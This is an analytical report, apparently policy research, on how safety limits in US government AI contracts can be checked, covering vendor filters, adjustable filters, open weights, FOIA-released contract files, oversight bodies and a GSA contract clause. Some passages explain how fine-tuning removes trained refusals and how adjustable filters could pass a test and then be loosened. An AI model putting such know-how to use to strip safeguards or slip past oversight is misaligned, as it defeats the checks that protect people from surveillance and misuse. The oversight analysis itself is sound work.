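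The sentence could still have some value, though it gives Google no way to stop such uses. If Gemini failed in an autonomous weapon, Google might argue that it had warned the buyer. A court might also use the sentence to interpret an unclear clause elsewhere in the contract. Because Google has publicly said it remains committed to the "consensus" against these uses, a proven case would also embarrass it.

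OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has explained why the terms Google reportedly signed differ from OpenAI's.

### Filters that the government can have adjusted

OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, whereas Google reportedly has to help loosen or tighten its filters when the government asks. Google's filters would still be a technical limit, but the government, whose use they restrict, would decide how strict they are.

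The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to want a right to filter adjustments. A filter designed for the public may block an analyst who has to read terrorist propaganda or study a weapon, much as commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Without that right, the Pentagon would have to wait for the vendor to agree that the filter was wrong.

An adjustable filter could pass a test and be much looser the next day. An auditor would need the version and threshold records needed for OpenAI's classifiers, plus a log of who asked for each change and which category of request it affected. The log could be unusually good evidence because, although a request to relax a filter on tracking individuals would not prove surveillance, it would show an inspector which office to question and from what date.

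If Google's staff have to help make the changes, the company may at least learn what the government wants to loosen. It is not public whether anyone keeps a log, whether Google may decline a request, or whether "filters" includes refusals trained into the model, which are harder to change because that requires retraining.

How much Google can see of ordinary use is also unclear. The company says it gives the Pentagon API access, which lets users send requests and receive answers without holding the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training), but this leaves open who runs the servers and who may read the logs. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal on the day it was signed. According to The Decoder, they argued that classified contracts make it impossible for Google's representatives to know how the military uses the technology.

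### When the government holds the weights

NVIDIA and Reflection make open-weight models. Customers can download such a model in full, run it on their own hardware or in a cloud, and modify it (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called working with open-source providers "a new effort here at the department".

NVIDIA is supplying its Nemotron models, which support software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection had not released any model when the Pentagon announced their deal. It unveiled its first, Beam, on October 5 and published the weights on October 16, so outsiders could not test any Reflection model for more than five months after the announcement. Reflection has a similar arrangement with the Energy Department, which will be able to customise the models for its own data, according to Axios'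 *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

A vendor that hands over its model's weights no longer receives the government's requests, so it cannot monitor them. It can publish a safer version but cannot make the government install it, and it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine. The government can also choose whether to keep using any filters that ran beside the model.

Trained refusals stay in a model's weights until further training removes them. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove them deliberately if the examples show the model complying with forbidden requests. It can also weaken them by accident, for example when an agency fine-tunes a model only to improve its translation. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Beam came with code templates for fine-tuning and tools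 to measure how changes affect its capabilities and safety guardrails.

As with Claude Gov, the government can keep one version fixed for as long as it likes. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, a short code derived from the file's contents, and later check that the deployed file has the same fingerprint. It can also measure the effect of its own changes. In a hypothetical case, the original model refuses 950 of 1,000 forbidden test requests, but only 600 after the government fine-tunes it on intercepted messages. Because the government has both versions, it can repeat the test, attribute the drop to the fine-tuning and decide whether to accept it. If a vendor hosted the model, the government might see the same drop but be unable to tell whether the vendor had changed the model or a filter.

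Open weights make it easier for the buyer to examine a safeguard, but also easier to remove it, probably without the vendor ever finding out. The Pentagon's January AI strategy gives the department a motive to remove some safeguards.

### What a licence can still forbid

Once the weights are on a government machine, the vendor can limit their use only through the licence or contract. NVIDIA's public licence of April 2026, the *Open Model Agreement*, contains almost no limits on use. It grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to use, alter and pass on the model (NVIDIA, 2026). It does not restrict weapons or surveillance, including surveillance of Americans, and does not require users to keep any guardrail. Users must obey export and sanctions laws, and they lose the licence if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model.

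An earlier, stricter NVIDIA licence automatically ended a user's rights if the user bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail without a "substantially similar" replacement suited to the use. An auditor with access to the altered model could have tested for this, although the military might have argued that a weak guardrail suited its purposes. NVIDIA would have needed someone with access to report the breach. The 2026 agreement has no such clause, so even a full audit of an altered model would find no breach of that kind.

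The Pentagon may have negotiated different terms with NVIDIA. According to IntuitionLabs, licences also vary between Nemotron releases, so an auditor would first have to find out which release the Pentagon is running.

A company other than its developer may also supply the model. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a Palantir product for US agencies that uses Nemotron. NVIDIA's 2026 licence lets a company set its own terms for its modifications, so a contractor like Palantir could add limits that NVIDIA left out.

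Open weights can come with a usage policy. The Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads the company's weights and covers modified versions, "unless we have otherwise agreed in writing". A government could negotiate an exemption under that clause. If it didn't, the company would have a clear standard but no usage records to check against it, roughly the position Anthropic was in with Claude Gov.

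### NVIDIA's argument for inspectability

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argues that openness is an advantage in national security work. "Safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," he said, according to TechSpot. Reflection makes the same case in its mission statement, saying that open systems let more researchers find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards.

Giving the buyer the weights is a good answer to the Pentagon's complaint that Claude was a black box. The buyer can then run as many tests as it likes, trace how particular inputs affect the model's internal calculations, and refuse any update.

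But researchers can inspect only the version that the company publishes. If the Pentagon fine-tunes Nemotron on classified data, the altered copy will presumably be classified too, so outside researchers will not be able to examine the model that analysts use. Even researchers who have the weights cannot read a model's rules from them, and developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data, which makes a deliberately planted flaw harder to trace.

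The buyer benefits from inspectable weights only if it has time to inspect them. *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, a Reuters story carried by Republic World, reports that newer suppliers said the military had cut the time needed to bring a product onto secret and top-secret systems from 18 months or more to under three months. Faster approval does not prove that testing got worse.

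The larger objection is that Huang's argument concerns whether the model is safe for its owner, while a ban on mass surveillance protects other people from the owner. A thoroughly tested, very reliable model with no backdoors could still be highly effective for surveillance of Americans.

### From vendor-run service to government machines

In the table, the deals run roughly from the most vendor control to the least:

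| Arrangement | What the vendor can verify | What the government can verify | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cloud service with filters run by the vendor | Patterns in requests, if its staff may read them | How the service answers test requests, until OpenAI updates it | The wording of the clauses OpenAI chose to publish |
| Google: API access with adjustable filters | Probably which filters the government asks to change; its view of ordinary use is not public | How the model answers at each filter setting | Very little, since the contract is unpublished |
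| Anthropic: fixed model on partners' systems | Nothing after delivery | How the fixed version behaves, and perhaps its risk scores | What the two sides disclosed in court |
| NVIDIA and Reflection: weights handed over | Nothing after delivery | How the original and every altered copy behave, and its own usage records | How the published model behaves, but not an altered copy |

Google's place is uncertain. If it cannot see ordinary use, it may know little more than Anthropic did. The last row assumes that the Pentagon holds the weights itself, which the Pentagon has not confirmed. It could instead run the models in a cloud supplied by Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, and the host might then hold some of the usage records.

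With each step down the table, the government can verify more about the model and the vendor can verify less about the government. The Pentagon is best placed to check for a hidden refusal or a backdoor in the bottom row. That row also makes the surveillance ban hardest for everyone else to check, because only the organisation that the ban would restrict has the evidence.

In the bottom row, unlike the others, outsiders do have a copy of the original model. A university could measure Beam's refusals today and publish the results as a baseline. An inspector with the right clearance could then use Reflection's tools to measure how far a Pentagon version had moved from that baseline, if the department allowed it.

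## Released contract files, Congress and inspectors: what outsiders can check

An outsider checking a safety limit has to start with the contract, but the companies have published only the parts they chose. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and the Pentagon had to hand over contract files on four AI companies. The Intercept reported on the files on September 8, 2026.

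### What the files contain

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages covering the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government blacked out many passages. Where an amendment added new work for a company, the government hid the description of that work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

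Much of the readable text that The Intercept describes covers cooperation. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and threats, and the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models might do. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessments would serve the public better.

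The Pentagon may also give the companies its own test datasets for military tasks. A company could use these to fix a model that performs badly, but it could also train the model on the test. An auditor would therefore need separate questions that the company had never seen.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the files cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits. All four companies had agreed to refine their models for areas including "autonomous systems", months before Anthropic and OpenAI publicly defended red lines on autonomous weapons. Her doubt is reasonable, but the phrase also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as driverless supply trucks.

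Anyone can search federal spending databases without a lawsuit, but they contain little about limits on use. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found a $3.5 million contract for AI training at the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under the agreement widely reported as worth $200 million. The Cyber Command contract was active when OpenAI announced on March 2 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. The contract does not contradict that announcement because Cyber Command is not one of those agencies, though one officer has led both it and the National Security Agency (NSA). An auditor can still use the contract to identify where to ask for a list of accounts.

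The databases aren't fully reliable either. Poulson reports that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subcontracts with OpenAI, and that they had not been removed.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of OpenAI's files is labeled P00003, which normally marks the third modification of a federal contract. It describes work that OpenAI would have to deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". According to the definition quoted by The Intercept, these models are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

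The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the files was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.

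Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, then contacted the outlet. He suggested the file might be a draft but could not say why FOIA officers had released it. He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the file "was not the final version of that document" and that the government would provide the right one, but gave no definite date.

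OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. On September 13, TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* noted that OpenAI had not made the complete contract public. There appear to be no later reports that the Pentagon has released the correct version.

The two denials differ slightly. The Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which would be true even if the parties had agreed to it on February 6 and removed it three weeks later. Evans said OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language, which, if true, rules that out. A misfiled draft is probably the better explanation, because both parties deny the clause and continuing litigation could expose a lie. But outsiders can't confirm this, because the government blacked out all the text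 under the same heading about Mission Models in the February 27 amendment.

Lawyers can read a contractual limit, which is supposed to be its advantage. But if the denials are right, the government's own lawyer read the wrong document in this case and vouched for it. An auditor would need the signed text and proof that the signature belonged to that version.

Even the right text might be hard to apply. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. OpenAI says it was and remains "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. These positions don't entirely conflict, because a company could train a model to refuse very little and rely on classifiers around it to block forbidden requests.

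The file also gives no number for "minimal" and does not describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 1,000 ordinary intelligence requests and 900 of 1,000 requests to track American protesters. If analysts almost never send the second kind, its overall refusal rate will be minimal, as would the rate of a model that complies with everything. An auditor would have to test the two kinds of request separately to tell whether the clause had weakened a safeguard.

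### The redacted "System Oversight" section

The February 27 amendment extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. It also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring or to the Pentagon's own supervision of the system. The redacted text might specify who can read flagged requests and whether the Pentagon can override a block. OpenAI's claim of independent verification largely depends on those two points. Someone with the unredacted pages could check all of this in a few minutes.

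The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't establish that only OpenAI negotiated oversight. OpenAI's section appeared in the amendment for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the equivalent agreements with the other companies. Those agreements might contain similar terms, perhaps under another title.

Until the government releases those agreements, the absence shows only that Google's and xAI's released papers lack a section with that name.

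### What each outsider can demand

Other outsiders have stronger legal powers than a journalist, but each can meet a different obstacle:

| Checker | What it can demand | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA requester | Records that an agency holds, through a lawsuit if necessary | Exemptions for secrets, confidential business information and drafts |
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, under subpoena | Claims of executive privilege, and slow enforcement |
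| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records, and contractors' documents under subpoena | The defense secretary, on national security grounds |
| Government Accountability Office | Agency records, and some contractors' records | Limits on access to intelligence records |
| Court | Evidence that bears on a case before it | The lack of anyone able to sue, or a claim of state secrets |

An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a FOIA request, and the requester can sue if the agency refuses or misses the deadline. The requester can then ask the judge to make the agency justify each deletion. The judge may read the deleted text privately but will usually defer to the government on what is secret.

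FOIA separately protects companies' trade secrets and confidential business information. That makes sense for a classifier's design, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a promise about what the Pentagon may do with the product, especially when OpenAI has already published that promise. FOIA covers agency records, so it would not reach OpenAI's own classifier logs unless the Pentagon had copies.

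The Pentagon can also make requesters wait. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (Valdez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation filed two more lawsuits over information requests to the military, though neither concerns AI contracts. In one of them, the Pentagon had acknowledged five requests about casualties in the Iran war but then missed the legal deadline, according to *The Intercept Sues Pentagon Demanding 'True' Casualty Figures From Trump's Iran War* (Prager). Prager adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has sought sweeping authority to withhold unclassified records from requesters.

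Reporters have learned even less by asking. After the 2025 awards, the Pentagon's AI office would not explain how it had vetted the four companies' models, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official cited "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, said he used to keep sensitive details from the press but thought he owed people an account of testing. He saw no reason for the office to withhold one.

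An inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal agency. The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the best placed to check compliance with the surveillance ban, because its investigators have security clearances and can demand the request logs and the case files behind them. If a classifier flagged a request, they could read the case file and interview the analyst.

The law limits the Pentagon inspector general's independence. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that needs operational plans or intelligence material if he decides national security requires it, though Congress must then be notified. The inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them, and may have to keep the findings classified. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, which gives any successor a reason to be careful.

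The Pentagon also has an office that independently tests weapons and other systems, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the department had recently cut it in half. An inspector general investigating a failed safeguard would have fewer earlier test reports to consult.

The **Government Accountability Office (GAO)**, which audits federal programmes for Congress, may be unusually well placed to check these deals. Federal law generally requires Pentagon prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let the GAO examine the company's records. There are exceptions and waivers, and any such clause in OpenAI's agreement isn't public. If the agreement has one, GAO auditors could ask the company and the Pentagon for their copies of P00003 and compare them.

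GAO auditors could also ask how often OpenAI had changed its classifiers and whether anyone had read what the classifiers flagged. They would have more trouble auditing the surveillance itself, because the GAO can't sue for records that the president has designated as concerning foreign intelligence. Like an inspector general, the GAO makes recommendations and relies on others to act on them.

**Courts.** Anthropic's lawsuit in California produced the best public evidence on how Claude Gov works, including sworn statements that neither side would otherwise have published. But Anthropic could sue because the government had openly punished it. If an analyst fed an American's location records into a model, that person would probably never know. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept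 their communications. The same rule could defeat a challenge to AI surveillance before a judge saw any logs.

Even if someone had grounds to sue, the government could argue that the evidence was a state secret. Courts can examine these limits closely after a vendor and the Pentagon fall out publicly, but they are much less useful for checking a contract that both parties are happy with.

### The senators' letters

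Senator Warner's office (2026) published letters that six Democratic senators sent on March 25 to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Kirsten Gillibrand, Tim Kaine, Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin asked each company the same nine questions and requested answers by April 3.

Some of the answers would be useful to an auditor. The senators asked which models each company had supplied and on which networks, and said the companies could send classified details by courier. They expressly included "Combat Support Agencies", which include the NSA, so a complete answer from OpenAI would let an auditor check its claim to have excluded that agency. They also asked whether the models had been trained or tested for bulk surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and requested the results.

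Two questions were about what happens after an employee discovers misuse. The senators asked whether staff with security clearances had a way to alert executives who lack them, and when the company would inform Congress. If a contract restricted the company from telling Congress, they asked for documents proving it. These questions were worth asking because OpenAI has never publicly explained how its cleared engineers would report a breach.

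Companies could easily satisfy other questions. The senators asked about enforceable protections against bulk surveillance "in violation of the law". A company whose contract only repeated existing law could truthfully cite that contract, even if the Pentagon remained free to search data it had legally bought. The senators also asked when each company would acquiesce to unlawful uses, but hardly any company would list such circumstances.

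The six companies could ignore the questions in the senators' letters without penalty, because Democrats were in the minority and individual senators can't issue subpoenas. Elizabeth Warren was still asking the Pentagon about its contract terms in July.

A vendor can also tell Congress only what it knows. The Intercept reports that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know. Because Claude Gov ran where Anthropic could not see it, a subpoena to the company might have produced the same answer, and a committee would have to get the logs from the Pentagon.

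### A new Congress and an order to contractors

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on January 3, 2027. Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Coons, who signed the March letters, is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, though he may leave to chair the Foreign Relations Committee. Companies could ignore lawmakers' questions in March, but they may soon face subpoenas.

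*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and government technology. It is not yet clear who would run these investigations. Some Democrats have proposed a special committee on AI, but incoming chairs were reportedly lobbying against it in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. An inquiry into one of these contracts could involve the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, whose members and staff do not all have the same access to secret material.

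The White House has moved to restrict what those committees can learn. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult his administration about any inquiry from Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that companies must withhold communications the White House considers privileged and coordinate on "appropriate responses". A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones.

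The order requires contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency even when a request covers no privileged material, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, warns that a company could face contempt proceedings if it withholds subpoenaed information without a valid privilege claim, and could lose its government business if it answers without telling the administration.

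The administration says it needs the order because members of Congress have been harassing private companies and because uncoordinated replies create duplicate legal disputes. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege, which protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations. There may be some case for applying it to messages between the Pentagon's Emil Michael and OpenAI's Sam Altman about how to handle Anthropic, but the case is much weaker for a signed contract with a private company.

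Even a weak claim could work for a while. If a committee subpoenaed the final P00003 from OpenAI, the company would have to notify the administration, which might tell it to withhold the document. OpenAI would then have to choose between defying the committee, which could take months to enforce its subpoena, and defying a customer that could suspend OpenAI's contracts sooner. No court has yet ruled on the order.

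The committee could ask the Pentagon instead, but White House counsel Will Scharf has also told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. In March the senators asked the companies about contractual limits on talking to Congress. Trump's order now imposes such a limit on every vendor, whatever its contract says.

### Bills that would write the limits into law

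A statute could avoid some of the problems with these contracts. If Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI to track Americans through purchased data, every contract that allows "any lawful use", including Google's, would exclude that use without renegotiation. Anyone could also read the law, though government lawyers could still interpret it in secret.

Congress would most likely legislate through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on both subjects. In the autumn, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act.

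The House passed its version of the act, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, but the Senate has not voted on its own bill, S. 4784, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. An attempt to limit debate on taking up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on July 14. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says that Senate Democrats blocked it in protest over the war with Iran, so the delay is weak evidence of how much support the AI rules have.

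One analyst cited by Banner and Backbone expects the act to be delayed until early 2027. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so both versions would then have to start again under Democratic majorities. That could help supporters of stricter limits, but Trump could still veto the result. For now, the surveillance and weapons limits in these deals depend on the contracts and older law.

Congress could also require regular reports on how the Pentagon uses AI, which would help even without a new ban. The reports could state how many requests classifiers flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how often the government asked a vendor to loosen a filter. An inspector general could then check a sample against the logs. A report that only certified compliance would be less useful, because it would add little to the assurances the department already gives.

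The administration might refuse. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has already declined to follow some directions in the previous year's act and claimed that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power. If it refused, Congress would have to use its control of funding or its other constitutional powers to force compliance.

### Audits of developers

Several recent measures promise outside audits of AI companies, but these audits are not a check on the government. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls and an external auditor, but no one can enforce it in court.

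An auditor working under the accord might examine how OpenAI tests a new model or controls access to its weights. If the audit covered classified products, the auditor could perhaps establish whether the company had built models with "minimal refusal rates". But the accord concerns the companies' conduct, and the Pentagon's analysts don't work for them, so an auditor hired by OpenAI would have no right to open a military case file and ask why an officer had searched for a particular person.

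State laws have the same gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes safety duties on large AI developers. A state can require a developer to disclose its safety procedures or submit to an independent audit. But it generally can't regulate how a federal agency does its work, so even a strict state audit would leave the surveillance ban unchecked.

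## The General Services Administration clause: what a civilian agency may test

A federal agency can inspect the AI model it pays for without new legislation if its contract gives it that right. The General Services Administration (GSA) includes the right in its new contracts for large language models. Clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026, lets the government test a model and suspend its use at any time, and requires the seller to report certain changes and violations. An earlier draft would also have banned models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies.

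The clause applies to purchases through GSA, so it does not govern the Pentagon's prototype agreements with OpenAI and other companies. It also exempts tools that a contractor uses only internally and products in which the language model is a minor feature.

### The March ban on refusals

GSA released its first draft on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The draft is dated February, so GSA probably started work before the order. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used the comment process for a contract update, which left very little time to respond. After extending the deadline to April 3, GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to answer them formally.

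GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the seller's or model provider's "discretionary policies". The clause took priority over any conflicting vendor policy or commercial agreement. The law firm Baker Botts summed up the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

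Suppose a model provider's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and the provider runs a classifier that blocks requests to track named people. An official asks the system to trace a benefits claimant's movements from purchased location records, which the agency's lawyers consider lawful, and the classifier blocks the request. Under the March draft, the seller would have broken its contract even though the safeguard worked as designed, and the blocked request would be the evidence of the breach.

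The agency could also have tested for breaches by sending lawful requests that the provider's policy forbids. If it sent 1,000 and the classifier blocked 950, it would have found up to 950 violations, so a more effective classifier would have left the seller worse off.

GSA added that the rule should not "be construed to require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Sellers would therefore not have had to remove refusals trained into a model, but an agency might still have treated such a refusal as a breach. Filters are separate from the weights, so the seller would have had to switch them off or have the provider do it.

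An auditor could easily count refusals but would also have to establish the reason for each one. A model may refuse because of its vendor's policy, because it can't do the task or because it misinterpreted the request, and the reply may look the same in all three cases.

The draft allowed an agency and a seller to negotiate changes to the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order, but not to the government's right to test or the clause's priority over vendor terms.

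### What GSA kept and dropped

GSA opened a revised draft for comment on June 17 (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, which is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| Provision | March draft | June draft | September text |
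|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | A narrower licence | A licence to use the model |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Forbidden | Ban probably dropped with the broad licence | No sign that GSA restored the ban |
| Conflict with vendor terms | The clause takes priority | The clause takes priority | The clause takes priority, subject to applicable law and mandatory contract clauses |
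| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow set principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the seller resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the end of the "sweeping" March licence among the protections that contractors gained in June. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, also welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026). The ban on refusals was in the same paragraph as the March licence, so it was probably removed too. FedScoop's account of the September text does not mention the ban, but a seller that relies on filters would still want to confirm that no version of it remains.

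The final clause still takes priority over vendor terms. A comparison published by Mondaq (2026) found that GSA left the basic rule unchanged, despite industry objections that it conflicts with the practice of buying commercial products on commercial terms. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the rule covers terms of service and click-through agreements.

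But priority matters only when two terms conflict. In March the licence for any lawful purpose conflicted with almost every limit a vendor might set on lawful use. Without that licence, a vendor's ban on tracking people may not conflict with anything in the clause, so it could still bind the agency. To remove the ban, an agency would have to negotiate its own "any lawful use" term.

### What the government can check

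Under the final text, the government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. An agency could use this right to black-box test a promised safeguard, though the results would not show why the system refused a request. The March draft specified that the tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users". This matters because a vendor's published results may come from a version with different filters, as commercial Claude differs from Claude Gov.

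The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. Secrecy stops a vendor from training a model on the questions, but it also stops the vendor from checking whether a poor result was fair. The trade group ACT asked GSA to give contractors a fixed description of its benchmarks when they sign (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). GSA could address most of both concerns by describing what it measures without revealing the questions.

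The clause also requires sellers to report changes, which addresses the "version drift" that Wei and Shu warned about. A seller must give 30 days' written warning of a material change, such as adding or replacing a model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less accurate. But the seller judges which changes are material, so a series of small changes might never trigger a notice, even if together they weakened a safeguard considerably.

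The seven-day rule expressly covers changes that weaken guardrails. A vendor that makes its model refuse more would have to report the change only if it also reduced performance or fell under another notice rule. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was that a future model might refuse too much, which the seven-day rule would not clearly have covered. An agency can partly protect itself by repeating the same tests every week and looking for sudden changes in the results.

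Sellers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the seller has "actual knowledge" of the violation, so a seller that doesn't look for violations may have nothing to report. The Legal 500 lists a separate 72-hour deadline for incidents affecting government data, with daily updates until the seller resolves the problem. Neither duty requires a seller to report an agency for misusing the model.

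For systems that retrieve documents or carry out several steps before answering, the agency gets a summary of the steps the system records. MeriTalk reports that the summary must be available through the user interface, where there is one, and through an administrative audit trail that other software can read. If an assistant flags a benefits claim as suspicious, for example, the summary might show that the assistant searched two databases and found different addresses. It would not show why the assistant treated the difference as suspicious, because the clause does not require an explanation of the system's internal reasoning.

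The required summary is also only as complete as the system's records. The March draft set a minimum that included links to sources and any decision to send a request to a different model. These details could help an auditor discover that a vendor was handling sensitive requests differently. The same records could help an inspector general check the agency itself, for instance by finding an office that had repeatedly searched for the same person.

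The government may suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance issues. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) praised the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways". An agency with this right also has less reason to declare an unwanted supplier a security risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

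An agency can suspend a model without proving a fault, so outsiders can infer little from a suspension about whether the model failed. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the seller's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

### Duties of effort and duties of result

GSA twice changed how firmly it required truthful and neutral answers. In March it asked sellers to make "commercial efforts" to follow its "unbiased AI principles", which called for truthfulness and forbade manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". In June it required sellers to *ensure* that the model met these standards. In the September text, it asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

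The June wording imposed a duty of result, which a seller breaches if the promised result does not occur. The September wording imposes a duty of effort, which a seller can meet even if the model sometimes fails, so checking compliance requires different evidence.

Suppose an agency asks two models the same 1,000 factual questions, and the first gets 40 wrong and the second gets 20 wrong. Under a strict duty to ensure truthfulness, both sellers have broken their contracts, and the wrong answers are enough to prove it. Under a duty of reasonable efforts, the first seller may have complied if the developer tests every release and corrects the errors it finds. The second seller could be in breach, despite the better score, if nobody tried to make the model accurate.

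An auditor checking the developer's effort therefore needs its test plans, test results, and records of what it repaired and why it released a model with known faults. Most of these records are inside the company. The clause lets the government request documents on testing methods, but the June draft excused sellers from disclosing trade secrets. If GSA kept that exception, sellers could withhold some of the most useful evidence.

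GSA was still right to abandon the June wording. Every current language model makes factual mistakes, so a strict duty would have put every seller in breach from the start and let agencies choose which ones to punish. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, welcomed the change and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

The same distinction applies to safety promises. A buyer can test a vendor's promise that a filter will block 95% of a defined set of forbidden requests. If the vendor promises only reasonable efforts to block them, a poor test result would justify questions but would not by itself prove a breach.

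Sellers must still provide documents about "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA deleted its list of those principles. An executive order also requires agencies to buy only models that follow such principles. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), said could mean very different things to different people. An agency could therefore fail a model on a vague standard and then suspend it without having to show a breach.

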